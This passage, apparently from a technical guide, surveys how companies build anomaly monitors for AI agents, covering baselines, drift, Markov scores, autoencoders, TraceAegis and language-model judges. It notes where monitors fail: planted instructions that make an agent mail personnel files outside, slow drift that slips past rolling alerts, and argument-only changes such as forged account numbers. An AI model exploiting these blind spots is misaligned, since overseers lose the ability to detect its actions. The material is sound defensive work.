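A monitor can estimate how often a new agent normally takes an action by combining the agent's own record with that of its peers. If the agent took the action in *k* of its *n* sessions and its peers take it in a share *q* of theirs, the estimate is (*k* + *mq*) / (*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of sessions the peers' record counts for. Suppose the peers contact outside advisers in 4% of sessions, the new agent did so in 10 of its first 50, and *m* is 200. The estimate is (10 + 8) / 250, or about 7%, well below the agent's own 20%, so the monitor would raise some false alarms about normal work. After 2,000 sessions, 400 of them with such contact, the estimate is 18.5%, and the peers' rate has little effect on it.

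The company should choose a small *m* if the peers differ a lot. It also needs the same event fields for every peer, and a common format such as the AEBA draft would help. Pooling agents with different roles is worse than having little data, because an invoice agent could then open personnel files without looking unusual.

### ProvAgent's separate tolerances

Even agents with plenty of history differ in how much their behaviour varies. A fixed tolerance would flag too many sessions of a varied agent and too few of a regular one. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) gives each class its own tolerance. The system monitors processes, files and network connections in operating-system logs. Language-model agents investigate its alerts, but it does not monitor those agents.

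ProvAgent assigns each of these entities to a class by its declared identity, which is the program name of a process, the name of a file or the port of a connection. A neural network converts the entity's behaviour into a point in 32-dimensional space, and training moves members of the same class close together. The centre of a class is the average of its normal members. ProvAgent sets the radius to the smallest distance from the centre that includes at least 98% of them. It flags an entity that lies outside its own class's radius, or closer to another class's centre than to its own. A web server that starts to behave like a file-search program can therefore raise an alert that names the file-search program.

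A smaller *ε* makes the radius larger, which should mean fewer alerts. But Yan and colleagues report more false positives with smaller values, which doesn't fit their formula, so anyone who adopts the method should test this setting on local data.

They evaluated ProvAgent on recordings of simulated attacks organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one recording, it found 71 of 118 attack-related entities and wrongly flagged 6,574 of about 699,000 harmless ones (just under 1%), so only about one in 94 of its alerts was correct. Each of the six systems they compared it with either raised several times as many false alarms or found at most eight attack-related entities. Many false alarms in their tests came from programs that behave alike at this level, such as one that moves files and one that only waits.

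Giving each class its own radius should also work for AI agents. The invented company could treat invoices and staff records as two classes, each with its own centre and radius, using features of sessions instead of system calls. Comparing each session with the other classes would also be useful, because an invoice session that resembles staff-records work is worth checking. With *ε* at 0.02, the radius alone would flag about 20 normal sessions a day. Each class also needs at least 50 sessions, because with fewer, the radius has to include all of them to cover 98%, and the most unusual session sets its size.

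Identity predicts behaviour less well for agents than for programs. You can tell a lot about what a program's code will do from its name, but an agent called "invoice assistant" can do anything its tools permit. Yan and colleagues didn't test their method on such agents.

### Bad sessions in the learning data

ProvAgent and AgentGuardian both assume that no attacks occur during the learning period. Suppose a planted instruction makes the administrative agent mail one personnel file a day to an outsider while the company collects its first 14 days of data. The baseline's 1,400 sessions for staff records then include 14 of these, so the monitor will treat the next one as uncommon but not new.

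Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Leaving out everything below 2% would remove the 14 bad sessions, but also rare, legitimate actions such as correcting a mistaken payment. It would not catch a fault that is present in every session from the start, such as an agent copying every invoice to a public folder. To find such a fault, somebody has to compare the sessions with what the agent was supposed to do.

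Reviewers can't read all 14,000 sessions. If they read 300 chosen at random, they have a 26% chance of including at least one of the 14 bad ones, compared with about 97% if they choose the 300 from the staff-record sessions. It therefore makes sense to concentrate the review on tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. The company should also keep the original events for as long as its privacy rules allow, so that it can remove a bad session discovered later and rebuild the baseline.

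### Slow drift

A fixed baseline becomes outdated as suppliers, staff and procedures change. AWS recommends updating it with a rolling window, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. But an update can also make unwanted behaviour part of the baseline.

Suppose the agent opens 5% more personnel files each week, perhaps because it has begun to gather more background than its tasks need. If the monitor compares each week's count with the average of the previous four weeks, the count is always about 13% above that average. An alert set at 30% never fires, although after a year the agent opens more than 12 times as many files per week as at the start. The company can catch this growth by also keeping a fixed copy of an approved baseline. If the rolling average can't exceed twice the approved figure without a person's approval, someone will have to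 review the growth within about four months.

The company also has to decide what to do with flagged sessions when it updates the baseline. If it leaves them all out, it loses the unusual but legitimate ones, so the baseline gets narrower with each update and causes more false alarms. It is better to permanently exclude only the sessions that reviewers have confirmed as bad, and to hold back those still under review until the review is finished.

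A count may drift because the work has changed or because the agent has. AWS distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. If the number of staff has doubled, the agent can be expected to open more personnel files. To check whether the agent itself has changed, the company can replay a fixed set of test tasks every week in a copy of its applications and see whether the agent opens more files than before on the same tasks.

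A baseline should include several runs of each task, because a model's behaviour varies even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which researchers asked the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions again. The answers differed in 2.8% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4.

### Sudden shifts and deployment records

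Replacing an agent's model can suddenly change its behaviour. When Abaev and colleagues switched from GPT-4.1 to the smaller GPT-4o mini in their two applications and kept the tools and tasks the same, the number of harmless runs that failed because of the model's own errors rose from 6 to 37.

New tools can also make a detector flag normal sessions as attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names from detectors they had trained on labelled attacks. When every tool name was hidden, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that combined tool counts with general features, and from under 5% to 74% for a neural network that read the sequence of calls. When the researchers also hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, the network's false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, but the network still became worse at telling attacked sessions from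 normal ones.

To interpret a shift in an agent's behaviour, the company needs a record of when each deployment happened, which model, prompt, tool or permission changed, who approved it, and what effect the team expects. The release system should write this record, because an agent with write access could use it to excuse its own behaviour. Suppose version 3.3 of the administrative agent goes live on 23 November with a tool for reading scanned invoices, and the monitor finds three changes in the agent's behaviour that day.

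| Change | Expected effect of the deployment? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of invoice sessions use the scanning tool | Yes | Learn it as normal for version 3.3 |
| Invoice sessions are one step longer | Yes | Learn it as normal for version 3.3 |
| 3% of staff-record sessions mail an attachment outside | No | Raise an alert |

The deployment explains only the effects that the team expected. If the company silenced every alert for a week after each release, an attacker could wait for the next release. The attachments may be a side effect of a reworded prompt, but someone should check before they become part of the baseline.

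Some changes have no deployment record because the model's provider made them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although the model name stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o that produced a strong effect across eight runs in May 2026 and none across eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the experiment could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

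When an agent's behaviour shifts without a recorded cause, the company can check whether other agents on the same model changed at the same time. If they did, the provider is the likely cause, and replaying the test tasks should show the same change. If only one agent changed and it still behaves normally on the test tasks, the company should look at its incoming messages and credentials.

When the provider announces a new model version, *Recursive Governance* (2026) prescribes suspending the agent, discarding the old baseline and the recent sessions, retesting the agent, and building a new baseline before it returns to work. This prevents a comparison with an outdated baseline, but invoices go unprocessed in the meantime. If the provider still offers the old version, the company can leave it running while the new version, blocked from sending mail or entering payments, works through copies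 of recent tasks. Those runs then serve as the new version's first baseline.

### Profiling agents or modelling risky actions

AWS thinks companies should profile individual agents despite the effort involved. It argues that a coding agent and one that answers questions from documents have very different normal patterns, so sharing thresholds between them causes false alarms or missed detections. The same problem can arise within a single agent, as the table of invoices and staff records shows.

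Exabeam's February 2026 feature brief, *Agent Behavior Analytics*, describes a different approach. Its five models look for actions likely to indicate misuse "instead of profiling individual agents". They cover first-time or unusual actions, guardrail violations, signs of malicious prompts or data theft, and suspicious events in agents' own logs. Such models can monitor many agents at once, including those that disappear before they have a history. They also suit companies that can't tell which accounts belong to which agent. But they have the same weakness as fixed rules, because someone must have judged an action risky beforehand. To recognise a first-time action, a detector also needs a record of earlier actions, whether the agent's or a user's.

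By July, Exabeam had moved closer to AWS's position, at least for some agents. Its white paper recommends giving an agent its own user identity where possible and building a baseline for it as one would for an employee. For chatbots, Exabeam models the user's behaviour. For agents that use several credentials, it looks for anomalies in how they carry out tasks. Exabeam is still working on linking those credentials to one agent.

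Neither company publishes detection rates that would settle the matter. Per-agent baselines seem worthwhile for the administrative agent, because it has a stable role, a table of its accounts and 1,000 sessions a day. A list of risky actions is better for a script that an employee's agent starts once and deletes an hour later, because the script will never have a useful baseline.

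## Scoring the frequency and order of actions

Once a detector has a baseline, it can give each new session an anomaly score. The simplest detectors need only the names, frequency and order of the agent's actions, so they work even on logs that leave out message text.

### Counts and rare actions

One of the oldest scores measures how far a count lies from its average:

*z* = (count − average) / standard deviation

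The standard deviation describes how much the count usually varies. In an earlier example, the administrative agent sends 60 personnel files to a new pension adviser in one afternoon. If it normally opens 12 files in an afternoon, with a standard deviation of 4 (both figures invented), *z* is (60 − 12) / 4 = 12. A common threshold is 3, because a count that follows a bell curve is at least that many standard deviations from its average only about 0.3% of the time. But an agent's counts rarely follow a bell curve, because payments bunch together at the end of the month and one supplier may send 40 invoices at once. Scores above 3 will therefore be more frequent than a bell curve would predict. Comparing a count with the 99th percentile of past counts is often better, because it requires no assumption about their distribution.

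The formula fails for an action that has never happened. In 1,400 staff-records sessions, the agent never emailed an attachment outside the company, so the average and the standard deviation are both zero and *z* is undefined. A detector can instead score an action by its rarity, −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of past sessions that contain the action. Each halving of *p* adds one bit to the score. An action that occurs in half of all sessions scores 1 bit, and one that occurs in one session in 1,024 scores 10. An action that has never occurred would score infinity, so the usual remedy is to add one to every count. For the outside attachment, *p* becomes (0 + 1) / (1,400 + 2), so the score is about 10.5 bits.

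Neither score depends on the order of actions. If the agent enters a payment before looking for the purchase order, all the counts are the same as in a normal session.

### A Markov model of the next step

A first-order Markov model gives the probability of each action given the action just before it, and ignores everything earlier. To build one, the company counts how often each action follows each other action in the baseline, and again adds one to every count:

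P(next | current) = (times "next" followed "current" + 1) / (times anything followed "current" + kinds of action)

Suppose that in six days the administrative agent opened a personnel file 480 times and never mailed an attachment outside as its next action. If the log distinguishes 20 kinds of action, the probability of that transition (a move from one action to the next) is (0 + 1) / (480 + 20) = 0.002. A session's anomaly score is the average of −log₂ P over its transitions, where P is the probability of each transition. The table compares shortened versions of a normal and a bad staff-records session, with invented probabilities.

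| Session | Transition | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Read message → open personnel file | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Normal | Open personnel file → enter change | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Normal | Enter change → post in team chat | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Bad | Read message → open personnel file | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Bad | Open personnel file → mail attachment outside | 0.002 | 8.97 |

The normal session averages about 0.33 bits per transition and the bad one about 4.6. An unseen transition also scores higher as evidence against it accumulates. After 1,120 openings of a personnel file without an outside attachment, the same step would score about 10.2 bits instead of 9.

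Averaging can hide a single bad step in a long session. If 49 ordinary transitions average 0.33 bits and the fiftieth has a probability of 0.002, or about 9 bits, the session averages 0.50 bits. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the average score together with the highest single score, the share of high-scoring steps, and the change from the first half of a trace to the second.

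The model scores each action using only the one before it, which is a more serious weakness. For example, an agent might open a personnel file, read a supplier's message and then mail the file to an outsider. With one baseline for the whole agent, the last step looks ordinary because the agent often mails attachments after reading suppliers' messages. A second-order model, which uses the previous two actions, would catch this case but needs far more data. With 20 kinds of action, a first-order model has 20 × 19 = 380 free probabilities and a second-order model has 400 × 19 = 7,600.

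*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a test for whether the longer memory is worth its cost. The test uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each free probability:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the recorded traces, and *k* is its number of free probabilities. If the result is positive, the first-order model is the better choice. In the example, a model with two actions of memory would be better only if it raised ℓ by more than 7,220. Cho and colleagues found that two actions of memory lowered their detectors' average AUROC by 0.021.

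### How much the previous action reveals

Cho and colleagues studied 12 public datasets of agent traces, each with 6 to 42 kinds of action. Knowing the previous action reduced the uncertainty about the next one by 51% to 68%. For SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, the average score was 2.85 bits when based only on the overall frequency of each action, and 1.07 bits when the previous action was also known. This is like narrowing the next step from about seven equally likely choices to about two.

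They also tested whether altered traces still contained only familiar transitions. On eight datasets, at least 99.9% of shuffled traces contained an unfamiliar transition. Missing steps were harder to detect, and on the worst dataset 39% of traces with one step removed still contained only familiar transitions. This matters because the administrative agent is more likely to skip the purchase-order check than to do everything in random order.

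Surprising transitions can help to predict failure. A classifier that used them reached an AUROC of 0.94 on its best dataset and 0.80 on SWE-agent. The surprise score alone would probably do worse, because the classifier also used message lengths and error rates and had learned from runs labelled as successes or failures. Checking only whether each transition had occurred before was no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.5), evidently because most failed runs consist of familiar transitions.

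A Markov model needs examples of every legitimate transition, so it takes more data than the rule of three suggests for a single action. If there are *r* transitions and each appears in at least a share *p* of traces, the chance of missing any of them is at most δ after

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) × ln(*r*/δ)

traces. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Cho and colleagues get about 693 traces. If the invented company has 200 legitimate transitions and wants to include those that occur in one session in 1,000, it needs about 8,300 sessions. That takes just over eight days for the agent as a whole, but 83 days for a separate staff-records baseline at 100 sessions a day.

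Cho and colleagues also built one set of transitions from the traces of four models doing customer-service tasks, and it covered each model's traces completely. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. *Taxi* (2026) compares four models checking code for vulnerabilities and finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 tended to consult a tool with known vulnerability patterns just before concluding, while two Gemini models rarely did. These findings are compatible, because models can share the same set of transitions but use them at different rates. A Markov score depends on those rates, so the company should estimate them again for each new model.

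A transition can also be harmful without being rare. *SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a Markov model to five risk levels instead of actions, using 2,375 transitions from 285 labelled traces. Agents moved straight from the "mild" level to a violation 13% of the time, which gives a surprise score of only 2.9 bits. A company with labelled traces can use such a model to estimate the chance of a violation directly. Modelling five levels also requires much less data than modelling 20 kinds of action.

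### Isolation forests

A Markov model scores one transition at a time, whereas an isolation forest compares whole sessions on several features, such as their length, the number of files opened and the number of messages sent. It picks a feature at random and splits the sessions at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting each group this way until every session is alone or it reaches a set limit. The forest repeats this process many times and averages the number of splits needed to isolate each session. As *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) explains, anomalies are rare and different from other points, so fewer random splits isolate them.

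Suppose one session opens 60 personnel files and all the others open between none and five. A random cut between 0 and 60 isolates the unusual session 55 times out of 60. The forest can also find rare combinations of ordinary values, such as one personnel file and one outside attachment in the same session, by making a cut on each feature. But the forest doesn't account for the order of actions unless the company adds it as a feature, for example by including the session's highest Markov score.

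These methods do poorly at detecting reasoning errors. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors, including an isolation forest, on teams of agents that solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Among the detectors that learned without labels, only language models picked up a meaningful signal, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. The best detector trained on labelled errors reached 0.88. Wrong choices about which puzzle to attempt next were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across methods.

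The benchmark is a hard test for an isolation forest because about 20% of the actions were errors, so anomalies were not rare, and because a wrong answer to a maths problem can come from an ordinary sequence of steps. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that an isolation forest would detect an agent misreading an invoice.

### Autoencoders and LumiMAS

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it trains only on normal sessions, it learns the relationships that usually hold between features. Suppose the administrative agent normally takes about four seconds per tool call. A 200-second session with 50 calls fits this pattern, but a 200-second session with five calls does not, and the network will probably rebuild it with a much shorter duration. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is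 the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAMAS 2026) uses autoencoders to monitor teams of agents. For each agent in a run, it calculates 35 execution features, including the duration, the gaps between steps, the number of failed tool calls, the number of different tools, the amount of text that goes into and out of the model, and the number of times the agent repeats an action. The first autoencoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It compresses and rebuilds the sequence of features. A second autoencoder does the same with numerical representations of the agents' text, and a third combines the compressed representations from both.

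The researchers collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each of seven applications, such as a trip planner and a program that writes Instagram posts. Each test set contained 100 normal and 100 bad runs. The table gives recall and the false positive rate for the five applications built on the CrewAI platform, with GPT-4o mini as the agents' model. The order-only detector is LogBERT, a neural network that learns normal sequences of logged events.

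| Failure | Execution features | Order only | Execution features and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 64% / 13% | 42% / 41% | 65% / 12% |
| Answers based on stereotypes | 63% / 46% | 89% / 87% | 65% / 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 83% / 40% | 87% / 72% | 84% / 24% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 97% / 9% | 97% / 5% | 94% / 6% |
| False information in the agents' database | 80% / 75% | 86% / 40% | 61% / 65% |

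Random guessing gives a recall equal to the false positive rate, so several of these results are little better than chance. The excellent results, for malicious instructions on a web page, came from an attack that lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another. This changes both the length of a run and the order of its actions. The attack in the administrative agent's bad session adds only one email, so it is much harder to detect.

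Attacks through the user's request show the same contrast. The execution features caught every attack that made the agent produce output in an invalid format, which took extra time and text, but only 58% of those that changed its behaviour under certain conditions. The false positive rate was 40% for both types of attack.

Solomon and colleagues summarise their results with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

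F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The invented detector from the beginning, with a precision of about 25% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.38. However, F1 depends heavily on the base rate. If half the sessions are bad, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Cho and colleagues report an F1 of 0.904 for their early-warning monitor for SWE-agent, but flagging every run would have given 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

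LumiMAS's combined detector averaged an F1 of 0.754, which is a smaller improvement over flagging every run than it seems. Its average false positive rate was 26.7%, which would mean about 267 false alarms a day at the invented company. Solomon and colleagues chose the alert threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set in which half the runs were bad, and this favours recall over a low false positive rate. They also needed examples of failures to set the threshold, even though the autoencoders had learned only from normal runs.

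LumiMAS takes a little over an hour of processor time to train and about 0.06 seconds to make a decision, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest language-model detector tested. Quick retraining is useful because LumiMAS is sensitive to changes in the application. When the researchers gave the trip planner a weather tool, the false positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. When they only reworded one agent's description, it rose to 27%.

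### TraceAegis: levels, units and rules

A neural network's score does little to show a reviewer which step was wrong. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more transparent system that learns the permitted order of tools from past traces. The system needs only a tool gateway's record of calls, inputs and responses.

One test agent helps patients decide which hospital departments to visit. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments, and then requests a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. A plain Markov model would treat the two orders as different paths, and might give a high score to a harmless pair of departments that never appeared together in its training data.

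TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. It starts with each tool's earliest position in any trace, then lowers these positions until no trace moves from a later level back to an earlier one. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and all the departments on level 3. The system then splits each trace into units that contain at most one tool from each level. The patient's trace becomes two units:

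- keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
- keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

A language model turns each unit into a rule with conditions, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". TraceAegis splits each new trace in the same way and checks whether every unit has occurred before. If one hasn't, it flags the trace as having an abnormal order. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the trace's conditions with those in the rules and flags a trace in which, say, foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department. The order check is only a lookup, so TraceAegis can flag some traces without using the slower language model.

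Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces had steps in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but a wrong connection between steps. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same model without TraceAegis scored 0.850 and 0.842.

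The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with test sets that contain equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. They imply that, of 300 normal traces in each test, about ten (roughly 3%) raised false alarms for the clinic and 21 (7%) for purchasing. These rates are much lower than LumiMAS's average, though the test material was easier. At the invented company, they would still produce between 30 and 70 false alarms a day.

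For the purchasing agent, the system found all 150 anomalies in the order of actions with each of the five language models tested. The meaning check depended much more on the model, catching 130 of 150 anomalies with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with the smaller Gemma 3.

Removing the tool hierarchy lowered F1 more than removing the rules did. On the clinic traces, F1 without the hierarchy fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, which is better than 0.499. Without separate units, the language model mixed visits to several departments into one confused rule. With the hierarchy but without the rules, F1 was still about 0.9.

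The researchers also tested TraceAegis in an exercise at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The system detected 132 of 140 order anomalies, a recall of 94%. The researchers give no false positive rate for the exercise, so the results don't show whether the system would be practical in daily use.

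### When order is informative

All three of these agents have workflows that their developers largely fixed in advance, so an unusual order of actions often means that something went wrong. The administrative agent's invoice sessions are similar, because the purchase order should always come before the payment.

Order is much less informative for open-ended work, such as research or answering whatever questions employees send. Suppose one normal trace uses mail, the document store and team chat in that order, and another uses team chat, mail and the document store. No arrangement with separate levels fits both, so the TraceAegis algorithm puts all three tools on the same level. Each tool then forms its own unit, and the order check accepts them in any sequence. With enough varied traces, the check accepts almost any sequence of tools.

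Coding agents fall in between. They often search, edit and run tests in recognisable cycles, as Cho and colleagues found with SWE-agent, but the commands and files vary a lot even for the same task. A company can measure where its agent falls by calculating the average surprise on new sessions, once from overall action frequencies and once from a Markov model. If knowing the previous action barely lowers the average, a detector based on order isn't worth maintaining.

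Even in a fixed workflow, an attacker can act without changing the order of actions. If a forged email gives a new bank account for a regular supplier, the agent will save the invoice, find the purchase order and enter the payment as usual, with only the account number changed. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports that detectors using only tool names and other metadata reached an AUROC of about 0.64 on tasks absent from their training data, because most of the attacks changed the content of the calls and responses.

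## Scoring the content of actions

Two calls to the same payment tool can have different effects. If a forged invoice changes only the account number, a detector has to examine the call's arguments to tell the fraudulent payment from a genuine one.

Sometimes the arguments aren't enough either. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to reconcile an invoice and pays it instead. The supplier and the amount are right, but the user had authorised only a review. The paper also tests three guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe, on pairs of traces with the same messages and actions. Only the description of the tool the agent called differed, and this made one trace in each pair unsafe. The guards' scores distinguished the unsafe trace no better than chance. So a detector that scores content should ideally also have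 the tool responses, the tool descriptions and the user's request.

### Comparing texts by their meaning

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for how large the numbers in each list are. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a payment confirmation might be (0.9, 0.1), a payment reminder (0.8, 0.2) and a page from a personnel file (0.1, 0.9). The confirmation would then have a similarity of 0.99 to the reminder and 0.22 to the personnel page.

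Embeddings give the invented company a way to catch an agent that pastes a personnel file into a message. Matching file fingerprints would miss the pasted text, but the message would be unlike those the agent normally sends to suppliers. Embeddings are much less help with the forged invoice, because a general-purpose network gives two different account numbers almost the same embedding. Checking that the account number exactly matches the one in the supplier's record takes less computation and works better.

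### Zavrak's comparison of features and models

Zavrak measured how much a detector gains from using the content of calls as well as their metadata. The detector computes one embedding of 384 numbers for a call's arguments and another for its response, and joins them into 768 numbers per call. It links consecutive calls, and adds a data-flow link where text from one response reappears in the arguments of a later call. A graph neural network then mixes each call's numbers with those of linked calls. The detector takes the average and maximum of each number over the session and uses them to classify the session as normal or attacked.

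The main test used RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It supplied 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an attacker had changed the arguments, the responses or, in 82% of cases, both. With tool names, response lengths and a code computed from the arguments, the network reached an AUROC of 0.640. With embeddings, the same network reached 0.917. Two of the three simpler models in the table matched or beat that AUROC with the same embeddings:

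| Model using embeddings | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without links between calls | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It received only the averages and maximums over the session, with no information about the links between calls, so nearly all the useful information was in the embeddings. Zavrak tested on tasks absent from the training data because random splits had inflated the scores.

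Even so, 0.975 may be an overestimate. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked ones came from a single model, GLM-4-Flash, so a classifier could partly have learned to recognise that model's writing. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't be used to identify which model had produced a session, but had too few normal GLM-4-Flash sessions to run a fair test on content. The embeddings also cover only the first 512 characters of each text, so a planted instruction further down a long email wouldn't affect the score.

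The graph network's recall depended heavily on what the attacker had changed. In one test split, it found 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses and 82% of those that changed only responses, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed only arguments. Swapping one file path or document number barely changes the embedding, according to Zavrak, and the forged account number is the same kind of change.

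Results were also much weaker on ATBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic traces that use more than 1,900 different tools. The graph network reached an AUROC of 0.762. The best model, a random forest (which averages the votes of many decision trees), reached 0.784, with a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 21%. Zavrak attributes this to short sessions and subtle attacks. The benchmark's design probably matters too. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and in some safe versions the agent meets the danger and handles it correctly. Both versions are then about the same subject, which is mostly what an embedding captures.

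### Trained classifiers and anomaly detectors

All of Zavrak's detectors are attack classifiers, which learn from examples of normal and attacked sessions which differences matter. Such a classifier can ignore harmless novelty, such as an invoice in Portuguese, and can recognise an attack made up of ordinary-looking steps if it was trained on similar attacks. It may miss a new kind of attack. A pure anomaly detector learns only from normal sessions, so it can flag new kinds of attack, but it will probably flag the Portuguese invoice too.

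Without labels, standard outlier methods detect faults poorly from embeddings. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and applied three of these methods to 1,000 normal traces and 836 faulty ones. An isolation forest had a precision of 43%, slightly worse than random flagging, since 46% of the traces were faulty. An autoencoder did best but found only 57% of the faults. Averaging makes a single odd step hard to detect among normal ones, as it does with Markov scores.

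Advani's own detector, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order and tries to rebuild the sequence, as LumiMAS does. It also learns to match each task description with its own trace rather than those of other tasks. After training on 5,752 normal traces, it had a recall of 91% and a precision of 94%, which works out at a false positive rate of about 5%. However, a language model made the faulty traces by inserting out-of-place steps, such as searching for new apps while changing a phone contract, which are much easier to spot than a changed account number. Advani also reports a recall of 86% on RAS-Eval, but the test included no normal sessions from that benchmark, so the detector could simply be flagging nearly everything there.

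Classifiers can do much worse on benchmarks they weren't trained on. Jiao and Anderson trained one that uses a language model's internal activity as the model processes a trace. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe traces, averaged 86.2% on six benchmarks when its training data included part of each, but 65.7% on benchmarks left out of its training data. Some of the drop comes from the benchmarks' different definitions of "unsafe". A company would have the same problem, since its own definition won't exactly match any benchmark's.

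A classifier also needs many labels. One of Zavrak's networks reached an AUROC of 0.944 with all the training labels and 0.800 with a tenth of them, and pretraining it on unlabelled normal sessions didn't help. The invented company might confirm a handful of incidents a year, so it would have to train on simulated attacks.

The choice of simulated examples determines what the classifier learns. If every example of "send email" is an attack, the classifier learns to treat the tool's name as a warning sign. To prevent this, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, generated training examples in groups of four: an unsafe trace, two safe versions that are identical up to the risky step, and a harmless trace that uses the same tools. Their small guard model averaged 83.0% accuracy on three benchmarks of whole traces, the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4.

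### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge a trace without special training. The company gives it the task and the record of steps, and asks whether anything went wrong. The model needs no baseline, can compare an action with the user's request, and explains its verdict.

On ATBench, GPT-5.4 found 87% of the unsafe traces, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 71% of the unsafe traces and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. It beat Zavrak's random forest on both measures without using any labels. Newer models probably do better. GPT-5.4 was worse at finding the cause, and named the right source of risk in only a third of the unsafe traces.

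A judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions and input. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into sessions at a simulated customer-support desk, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. When a judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the request and the final reply, it flagged a third of the faultless sessions and couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged. When it saw every step and had to check each one, it found all 200 of those faults and flagged none of 100 faultless sessions. With only 100 such sessions, however, the actual false positive rate could still be 3.6%, or about 36 false alarms a day at the invented company.

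The same judge caught only nine of 50 invented promises in the final reply, and eight of those nine had the same wording. It also did worse on mistakes that a real model made while running the desk, catching six of 13. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every faultless session.

Judges seem better at detecting wasted effort than damage. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general language models reached F1 scores of 84% to 90% for detecting needless repetition in the traces of web agents, but only 27% to 34% for detecting unintended side effects. Only 19 traces had side effects, so the exact scores for detecting them are uncertain. For an agent that enters payments, side effects are the most important thing for a monitor to detect.

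Some of a judge's apparent errors reflect disagreement among people about what an agent may do. *ScopeBench* (2026) compares a judge with five people who decided whether agents had stayed within their authorised scope. The judge agreed with them in 67 of the 68 cases where they were unanimous. It flagged nine of the 26 traces that the majority considered acceptable, but at least one person had also objected to eight of those nine.

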